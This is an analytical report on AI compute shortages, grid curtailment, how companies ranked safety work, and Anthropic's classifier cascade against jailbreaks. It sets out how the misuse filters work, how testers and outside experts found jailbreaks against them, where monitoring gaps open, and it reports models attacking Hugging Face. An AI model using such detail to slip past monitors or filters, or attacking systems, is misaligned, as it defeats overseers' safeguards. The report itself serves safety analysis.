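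The estimate also assumes that existing plants can comfortably meet today's peaks, which is doubtful in the region with the most data centers. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia, and holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. In July 2026, it secured 138,318 megawatts for 2028–29 (PJM, 2026). The price hit its legal cap and the shortfall in reserves grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

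PJM estimates that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. It has asked FERC to approve a "backstop" auction to fill the gap, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026), and its board has also proposed plans for curtailing data centers. Duke estimated that PJM could accommodate 18 gigawatts of new demand at a curtailment rate of 0.5%, S&P Global reports. That is about a quarter of the possible growth, so flexible data centers could delay the need for new plants by several years but could not eliminate it.

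### Who ranks the jobs

In London, Emerald's software took its job classes from the priorities already in the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. When the grid is short of power, the software may therefore cut power to the jobs that engineers ranked low long before, when they were dividing up chips.

In 2023, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reserved most of the machines in two clusters for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and ran evaluations at lower priority on the rest. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzes logs from these clusters, which had 4,704 chips in total, between March and August of that year. Evaluations were small and short but waited longest. In one cluster, they made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the chip time, while pretraining used 94%. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via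 Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes another scheduler that favors pretraining. It starts reserving machines hours before a large run arrives, and engineers then have to stop any other job still on them.

The Shanghai evaluations measured the general quality of models in training, and chips were in short supply. But safety evaluations run in much the same way, with a model answering thousands of stored questions and another program grading the answers. Interpretability researchers often run a model over stored text and record its internal numbers. Most of this is batch work, so it probably belongs in Flex 2 or 3, the classes that are easiest to pause, though this is an inference from how the work runs. Some tests don't fit these classes well, such as those in which experts question a model live or outside testers have access for only a few days.

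Emerald's two papers don't assign safety evaluations or interpretability to any class. OpenAI's customer guide *Flex processing* comes closest to a developer's statement on the subject. It recommends a cheaper service, which is slower and sometimes unavailable, for "non-production or lower priority tasks, such as model evaluations". Customers' evaluations mostly check whether a product works, so the guide is weak evidence of how OpenAI ranks its own safety tests. Anthropic has joined the alliance for flexible data centers, which gives it a reason to decide how to classify its own safety work.

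Protecting evaluations would barely affect other work if they used as small a share of power as they did in the Shanghai cluster. To cut that cluster's power by 25% without touching evaluations, an operator would have to cut everything else by 25.2%. Pausing evaluations saves almost no power, but a greedy policy would still pause them early if they were labeled flexible. An operator can prevent this by changing the label.

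### A delay or a cut

A paused test can resume where it stopped, so it loses only time. Suppose a company allows two weeks, or 336 hours, for tests before a release. A three-hour stop takes 0.9% of that. The company can still run every test if it delays the release by three hours. If the date is fixed, it has to drop some tests, find other machines or use up any spare time it had planned.

A heat wave could make this more serious, because a site with a 1% curtailment rate might take most of its cuts at once. If a full year's cuts, equivalent to 88 hours of complete shutdown, fell within the two-week test period, the tests would lose 26% of their time. Cuts during training can also shorten testing if the launch date is fixed, since a 90-day training run that loses 1% of its computing ends about 22 hours late. Even so, curtailment alone is a weaker reason to skip safety work than a permanent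 shortage of machines, which may mean the low-priority queue never empties.

On a live service, a misuse classifier that must approve an answer before the user sees it has to run as fast as the model, so it belongs in Flex 0 along with the service. If the operator moves requests to another state, the classifier has to be running there too, with enough capacity for the extra traffic. Nobody waits for the output of a monitor that reads logs afterward, so an operator could reasonably label it as batch work, but pausing it for three hours would give an attacker or a misbehaving model three more hours before anyone noticed.

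### The Virginia disconnections

Shortly after 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, and the voltage dipped again each time. NERC's *Incident Review* counts six dips in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal voltage. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

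Data centers protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries that takes over at once and lasts until the grid recovers or generators start. After one dip, a battery system normally returns to grid power within moments. But many sites also count the dips, and typically three within a minute make the site switch to backup and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. In all, about 1,500 megawatts disconnected. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centers involved at about 60.

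The computers had backup power, but the grid suddenly had too much electricity. Frequency and voltage both rose, though not to dangerous levels, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Planners prepare for the loss of a large power plant, which makes frequency fall, but they had never seen so much demand vanish after a fault.

NERC's review, published in January 2025, recommended that grid companies require computer models of large sites and agree with site operators on how quickly the sites may reconnect. It left open whether data centers should have to register with NERC. On July 22, 2026, a wire on another Northern Virginia line pulled loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and about 3,800 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes this as the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. Losing the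 first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which led more data centers to disconnect about a minute later. Most of the load was back within half an hour.

FERC has ordered NERC to file new standards for data centers by December 31, 2026. NERC's draft rules would require registration by the owners and operators of sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Grid companies would have to set connection requirements and collect data on how sites respond to faults. The first standards will not specify how deep a voltage dip a site must tolerate without disconnecting. Wharton expects that requirement in 2027, three years after the first event.

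### How much backup to build

Engineers use N to mean the equipment needed to carry a site's full load, with no spares. If a building needs four generators, N is four and N+1 is five. A 2N design has eight, in two separate systems that can each carry the whole load. Suppose each generator fails to start 2% of the time. All four generators in an N design start 92% of the time, while at least four of the five in an N+1 design start 99.6% of the time. The second system in a 2N design can also keep the site running if a burned-out cable or switchboard disables the first.

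Some AI training sites have less than N. Microsoft's Atlanta site has no generators or UPS for its accelerators, as described earlier, and SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Meta was putting accelerators in tent-like buildings without diesel generators to get them running sooner. These are only two companies and may not represent the industry, but the economics favor leaving out generators. By the IEA's figures, an idle hour at a 100-megawatt AI site wastes about $100,000 of equipment life. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt, generators for the site would cost $100 million, as much as 1,000 idle hours, and few grids in rich countries fail for anywhere near that long.

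Leaving out the UPS also saves power, because many systems lose a few percent of the electricity that passes through them. At a 4% loss, a site with 100 megawatts of computers would save 4 megawatts, enough for 30 Blackwell racks. But a server's own power supply typically bridges a gap of only about 20 milliseconds, and the shortest dip in 2024 lasted 42 milliseconds. Without a UPS or some storage in the racks, a site could drop off the grid at the first dip and lose its running jobs. A strict rule on tolerating dips could therefore require developers to install some of the equipment they left out.

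Generators also affect how much the ranking of jobs matters. When the grid runs short of power, an operator with enough generators can keep every job running, as long as its air permit allows it to use them. An operator without generators or large batteries has to make the whole cut in its computing, starting with the jobs it has labeled as able to wait.

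## OpenAI and Anthropic: what was cut when computing ran short

A grid emergency usually lasts a few hours, and paused jobs can resume afterward. When a company is short of computing for months, its managers have to decide which teams and customers go without. OpenAI made that decision about a safety team in 2023 and 2024, and people familiar with the team described the result. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ran short of computing in spring 2026. Their customers could see many of the cuts, but the effect on safety work is much harder to establish.

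### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team of about 25 people, after both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned down this team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

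The promise was also vague. According to one of the sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could still have kept its promise after giving the team almost nothing by May 2024, had it not disbanded the team.

The words "to date" mattered at least as much, because they tied the pledge to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company then grew much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The last column shows what a fifth of the 2023 amount would have amounted to later.

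| End of year | OpenAI's computing (H100-equivalents) | A fifth of the 2023 amount, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

These shares would be higher if OpenAI had counted chips it had ordered but not yet installed. Even so, OpenAI could have kept this promise to the letter and been using only 1% or 2% of its computing on the effort by the end of 2025. The full amount, about 20,600 H100-equivalents, was only 7% of the computing OpenAI added during 2024. Keeping the promise would have been hard in the autumn of 2023. It would have been fairly easy a year later, but the team no longer existed by then.

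Scarcity only partly explains the refusals. After resigning, Leike wrote that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

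Kahn's report is the best evidence so far of a company denying computing to a safety team while chips were scarce. Kahn does not say how often executives refused other research teams, so a full comparison isn't possible. No one in the report mentions electricity, and the team was asking for more of the GPUs that OpenAI already had.

OpenAI's reply to Leike may help explain which safety work is most likely to be cut. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. Those tests help the company release its next product. Research on a system that may not exist for years doesn't, so a manager who is short of chips can postpone it with little immediate effect on the company.

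### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has since reorganized its safety work more than once. In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that safety staff had come under a research leader.

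A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agree that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biology and other subjects, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. None of this shows how much computing the work receives. An executive in charge of both safety and research can more easily move chips between them, in either direction.

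OpenAI's actions that August are more informative. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and that early tests then suggested another model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the change as a shift of resources toward safety.

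OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of Sol, one of OpenAI's stronger models, use tools. OpenAI estimates that the system needs about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely by task. At that rate, a cluster already at capacity would complete 17% fewer monitored jobs.

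This 20% applies only to certain jobs, so it is much less computing than the 2023 pledge, which was for a fifth of everything OpenAI had secured. If those jobs took up a quarter of the company's computing, the monitoring would add 5% of the total. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring.

A company that wants more computing for safety can take it from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models both choices and finds that taking it from capability research delays later capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. OpenAI's pause fits this finding because, according to Liu, Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones.

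OpenAI did this under commercial pressure, since investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Some online commenters suspected that developers might use a safety pause to hide a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily check. But the expensive new monitoring is harder to explain that way. The most obvious difference from 2023 is that OpenAI's models had since attacked a real company.

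### What the companies rationed in spring 2026

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Other developers were restricting use too. The table draws on that article, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*, and Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026).

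| Company | Restriction | Who got less |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Limited free access to Gemini 3 after demand surged in November 2025 | Free users |
| Anthropic | Lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool | Users who kept the default |
| Anthropic | Made usage limits run out faster from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays | Subscribers |
| Anthropic | Stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate plans | Heavy subscribers |
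| Anthropic | Showed Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 plan in a test | About 2% of new sign-ups |
| OpenAI | Closed Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing | Sora's users |
| OpenAI | Set new daily limits | Subscribers to its Plus plan |

Most of these cuts fell on people who paid nothing or paid a flat monthly fee. A subscriber who uses Claude ten times as much costs Anthropic about ten times as much but brings in no extra money, whereas a business that pays by the token brings in more with every request. The companies seem to have first cut the use that earned them the least per chip. Safety research earns nothing directly, so by the same reasoning it would be among the first things cut, except for the tests a company must finish before it can launch a product.

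Some drops in quality had causes other than rationing. Anthropic attributed a month of poor results from Claude Code to three engineering mistakes: the lower reasoning effort it had introduced in March to make answers faster, a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denies degrading its models to cope with demand. Anthropic did admit that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours.

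### Demand, supply and caution

Rising demand was the most immediate cause of the shortage. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. A data center takes two or three years to build, so no developer can triple its computing in four months by building new ones. Users were also giving the models longer tasks. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that ten times as many users, each using AI ten times as heavily, would need close to 100 times the computing.

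Suppliers could not respond quickly either. Heim listed chips, memory and gas turbines among the shortages, and said they occur because manufacturers won't build factories based on a forecast, since a factory without enough customers can bankrupt its owner. The head of a cloud company said customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, according to Tech Brew.

AI companies face the same risk as their suppliers. If Anthropic rents too little computing, it loses customers, and if it rents too much, it pays for idle machines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said losing some customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. OpenAI was bolder. Its revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo.

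Anthropic's caution in buying computing capacity seems to have contributed a good deal to its shortage. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 1.74 million. By the following spring, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion and OpenAI's was $24 billion. Anthropic therefore had about 40,000 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of revenue, compared with about 73,000 for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the two companies count revenue differently and OpenAI has far more free users to serve. But they bought from many of the same suppliers in the same years, so an industry-wide shortage of power or chips cannot by itself explain why Anthropic's shortage was worse.

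### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic leased all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, the Memphis site that xAI had started up on gas turbines. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would provide more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and lifted the peak-hour restrictions on individual subscribers.

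Anthropic had larger deals, but they would take longer to supply computing. Amazon was to deliver nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom would not start supplying computing until 2027. Colossus 1 was available at once because its owner had already obtained the chips, the building and the power. The lease moved 220,000 chips from one developer to another without adding to the industry's total computing.

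SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), puts Anthropic's rent at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year, including some capacity at Colossus 2. At $60 per megawatt-hour, running 300 megawatts all year would cost $158 million, about 1% of the rent, so Anthropic was paying mostly for chips already installed in a working data center.

Anthropic also paid more to get computing quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this cost significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. Computing and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

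### Renting from competitors

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its Grok chatbot. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, are also its competitors, investors and customers. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from its orders, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

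The SpaceX lease is the clearest example of this dependence. By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had expanded it to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. Either side can end each agreement on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so the first could end by early April. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX requested the short term. Ninety days is far too short to build a replacement. If SpaceX wanted the chips back for Grok, Anthropic could face another shortage like the one in spring and might have to choose between customers and research within weeks. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX lease before its other sources of computing, because Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term computing as cheaper capacity opens.

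Some of that cheaper capacity is uncertain. In the amended filing, Anthropic's commitments of all kinds total about $895 billion. About $214 billion of this is for arrangements that can still be canceled or that depend on conditions, such as whether a partner can get financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4 billion of that $214 billion by September 2027. A construction freeze or a slow grid connection could therefore reduce its computing later in the decade, even though it has signed the contracts.

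Anthropic has begun to lease dedicated data centers, which it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures the space early and commits to chips later, when its needs are clearer. This makes sense if sites with power take longer to obtain than chips. It also reduces the risk that worried Amodei, because a data center costs much less without chips.

### Safety work during the shortage

Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Their safety teams therefore probably needed the most computing for pre-launch tests just when subscribers were running out of it.

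Both companies publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Comparing cards across releases can show whether a developer dropped a kind of test, but it is a poor way to detect a cut in computing, because a developer could try each question fewer times or test for fewer days and the card might still have the same headings. A longer card can also reflect a more dangerous model rather than a larger computing budget.

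Outside testing is another place to look for cuts. In 2025, before the shortage, METR and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In August 2026, a few months after the worst of the shortage, the institute reported on a routine cybersecurity evaluation of both companies' latest models, according to Liu. By November, OpenAI was giving outside evaluators more access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from a secure environment inside the company. Anthropic also plans to admit embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

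Outside testers therefore had closer access at the end of 2026 than in 2025. This doesn't show whether safety work was cut in March and April, because by the time access expanded, the summer's incidents had given both companies a strong reason to invite outsiders in, and both had more computing. Even with permission to study a model, an outside team may have to wait for machines to run it on.

When Anthropic described the shortage to Fortune and later announced the Colossus lease, it promised the new capacity to users but did not say whether its safety researchers had lost computing or would get more. This omission is weak evidence either way, because a company answering angry subscribers has little reason to discuss internal research. Without monthly figures for safety teams' computing use, outsiders cannot tell whether it was cut, held steady or increased.

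It is hard to tell whether Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos for safety, for lack of computing, or both. In April the company offered this larger and more expensive model only to selected organizations, saying that its hacking abilities made a wider release dangerous. Some observers wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing to serve it more widely. In June, after the Colossus capacity had begun to arrive, the company released a model of the same class to the public. By then it had also added new safeguards, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Either explanation fits this sequence. A restricted release reduces misuse and saves computing, so a shortage would have made the cautious choice easier.

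Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort saved computing, but it could also have weakened monitoring, because shorter chains of thought are generally harder to monitor. Nobody has reported that this happened, but it is one way rationing customers' computing could weaken a safeguard without anyone deciding to cut safety.

### How much computing goes to safety

The most detailed public figures divide computing between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has also compiled spending in dollars for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year, and the other two companies' figures come from their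 listing documents.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference computing | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Neither column lists safety work separately. Evaluations and interpretability research would normally count as R&D, and misuse classifiers as inference, so the split gives only an upper limit on the size of each kind of safety work.

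A company would gain little computing for customers by cutting safety research. Suppose that 5% of Anthropic's R&D computing in 2025, or $205 million, went to safety. Giving all of it to customers would have increased inference by less than 8%, when revenue was about to triple. A company that needed to free much more computing would have to take it from capability research, in the other 95% of R&D. But a manager who needs a few thousand chips this week might find the safety team's the easiest to take, as the Superalignment team's experience suggests.

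Researchers who want a more direct estimate have to use substitutes, such as publications. On the companies' main research pages, the share of posts about safety fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI in the years up to 2025. That count misses many safety papers that Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment site. Developers also keep most of their work on improving language models secret, so safety looks like a larger part of their research than it is. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its chatbots, which makes the safety share look smaller than it is. Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work on thousands of chips.

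Staff are harder to hide than computing use. The Superalignment team's 25 members were about 3% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in late 2023, but OpenAI had promised the team's work 20% of its secured computing, so the company did not expect the two shares to match. A count by team name would also show a cut that never took place if the Preparedness team's members now do the same work in other groups. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could reveal a change in hiring within weeks, though a posting shows only whom a company hopes to employ.

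Any estimate also has to distinguish a smaller share of computing from a smaller amount. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If its safety teams had used as much computing as before, their share would have fallen by 44%. That would count as a cut if larger models need more testing, which they probably do.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This lets its directors spend on safety when doing so is unprofitable, but it doesn't require a minimum amount. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies may understate that willingness when selling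 shares and overstate it in announcements from their safety teams.

Audited figures would be better than any of these substitutes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing and let an independent auditor check the result. In its made-up example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 19% for customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for research unrelated to capabilities, while 7% sits idle. The paper also proposes moving computing away from capability research, but the reports would be useful without that step. If Anthropic had filed one in February 2026 and another in April, anyone could have checked whether its safety teams lost computing when its subscribers did.

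## Anthropic's misuse filters: a safeguard made cheaper

Companies short of computing are tempted to cut safety work, but they also have a reason to make it more efficient. Anthropic has done this with its misuse classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. The 2025 version increased the computing Claude needed to answer users by almost a quarter. The version Anthropic described in January 2026 adds about 1%, and testers found it harder to get past.

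### What the filters look for

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get around that training. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone making a weapon needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful. Anthropic's first filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

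Anthropic builds the filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For example, it permits explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic fine-tunes other models, called classifiers, to tell them apart. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's request, and another read Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

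These classifiers need so much computing because they are language models themselves. If a classifier a quarter of Claude's size processes every conversation in full, it adds roughly a quarter to the computing, even though nearly all conversations are harmless.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic's first prototype was too strict and needed too much computing power to be practical. Its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. But 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

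Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers and gave them more examples of harmless content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without these classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, in a test with 10,000 computer-generated prompts. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing needed for inference by an estimated 23.7%.

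In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its filters that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody fully succeeded in the first five days. Four people then got answers to all eight test questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

### What the overhead costs a full data center

The 100-megawatt site in the first section has 80 megawatts for its computers and can produce 10.5 million reasoned answers an hour without safeguards. If the site is running at full capacity and its power use rises in proportion to computing, adding safeguards reduces output to 1 ÷ (1 + overhead) of that total.

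| Overhead | Answers per hour | Reduction | Power for classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 million | None | None |
| 1% | 10.4 million | 1% | 0.8 MW |
| 23.7% | 8.5 million | 19% | 15.3 MW |

The older classifiers, with a compute overhead of 23.7%, use as much power as about 118 Nvidia Blackwell racks, while the newer ones, at 1%, use as much as six. During a shortage, a manager would be strongly tempted to switch off the older filter, because doing so could free enough power to serve nearly a quarter more requests. Switching off the newer one would allow only about 1% more.

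### How the 2026 system works

In the 2025 filters, one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer, so they could miss answers that look harmless unless read alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing than the pair.

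Anthropic reduced the compute its filters need by using a cascade. The first stage uses little compute to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, every layer of the model produces internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Anthropic finds the weights by training the probe on labeled examples. The system uses a running average of the scores so that one odd token does not cause a flag.

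The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers Claude has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

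final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a cutoff of zero, the system would let the answer continue, so the classifier's score would have corrected the probe's false alarm. Combining the scores works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. In tests on past jailbreaks, the probe and one classifier together did better than two classifiers.

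### The cascade calculation

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a formula for the average cost of a cascade:

average cost = first-stage cost + share flagged × second-stage cost

Before adding the probe, Anthropic tried a cascade whose first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage. The small model flagged about 10% of traffic for the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that from the first stage. The probe removes nearly all of the first stage's compute and flags 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units.

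The table shows the results for all four systems. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing for classifiers (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
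| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's claimed 40-fold saving is for the final system relative to the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 = 43). Relative to the 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because a newer second-stage classifier had already cut compute threefold.

A 29-fold saving would reduce the original 23.7% overhead to 0.8%. This fits the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second-stage classifier would need the same computing while the model needed less. For a model that needs a fifth as much computing per token, the overhead would be about 5%.

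### How much safer the new system is

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If that rate had not changed and each attempt were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The computing savings are therefore much better established than the improvement in security.

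The later tests were in some ways harder for the system to pass, because Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 and given the testers sample questions with grading guides. However, experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A determined attacker might do the same to the final system.

How much the refusal rate fell also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic. The table, which remeasures the 2025 design, shows a drop of only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. Still, the final system refused only one request in 2,000 during the trial.

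Cunningham and colleagues did this work partly to reduce costs. They write that the earlier system's overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability of their system". The paper came out before the worst of the 2026 computing shortage, so it is evidence that ordinary pressure to cut costs can lead to a better safeguard. It doesn't show what a company would do in an emergency, with weeks to find more computing capacity and no time for a research project.

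### What protects current models

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organizations have to apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers run on every request to Fable and on the files, search results and saved memories that the model reads. They check for offensive hacking, risky biology, some work on building advanced AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. When they block a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the part already written, at $40 per million tokens for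 Fable 5.2, and then for the replacement answer.

The 1% figure comes from a filter for weapons alone, so it should not be applied to these models. Fable's filters cover more subjects and more material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows that the basic design is still in use, with a probe and a classifier screening for hacking in the same two stages.

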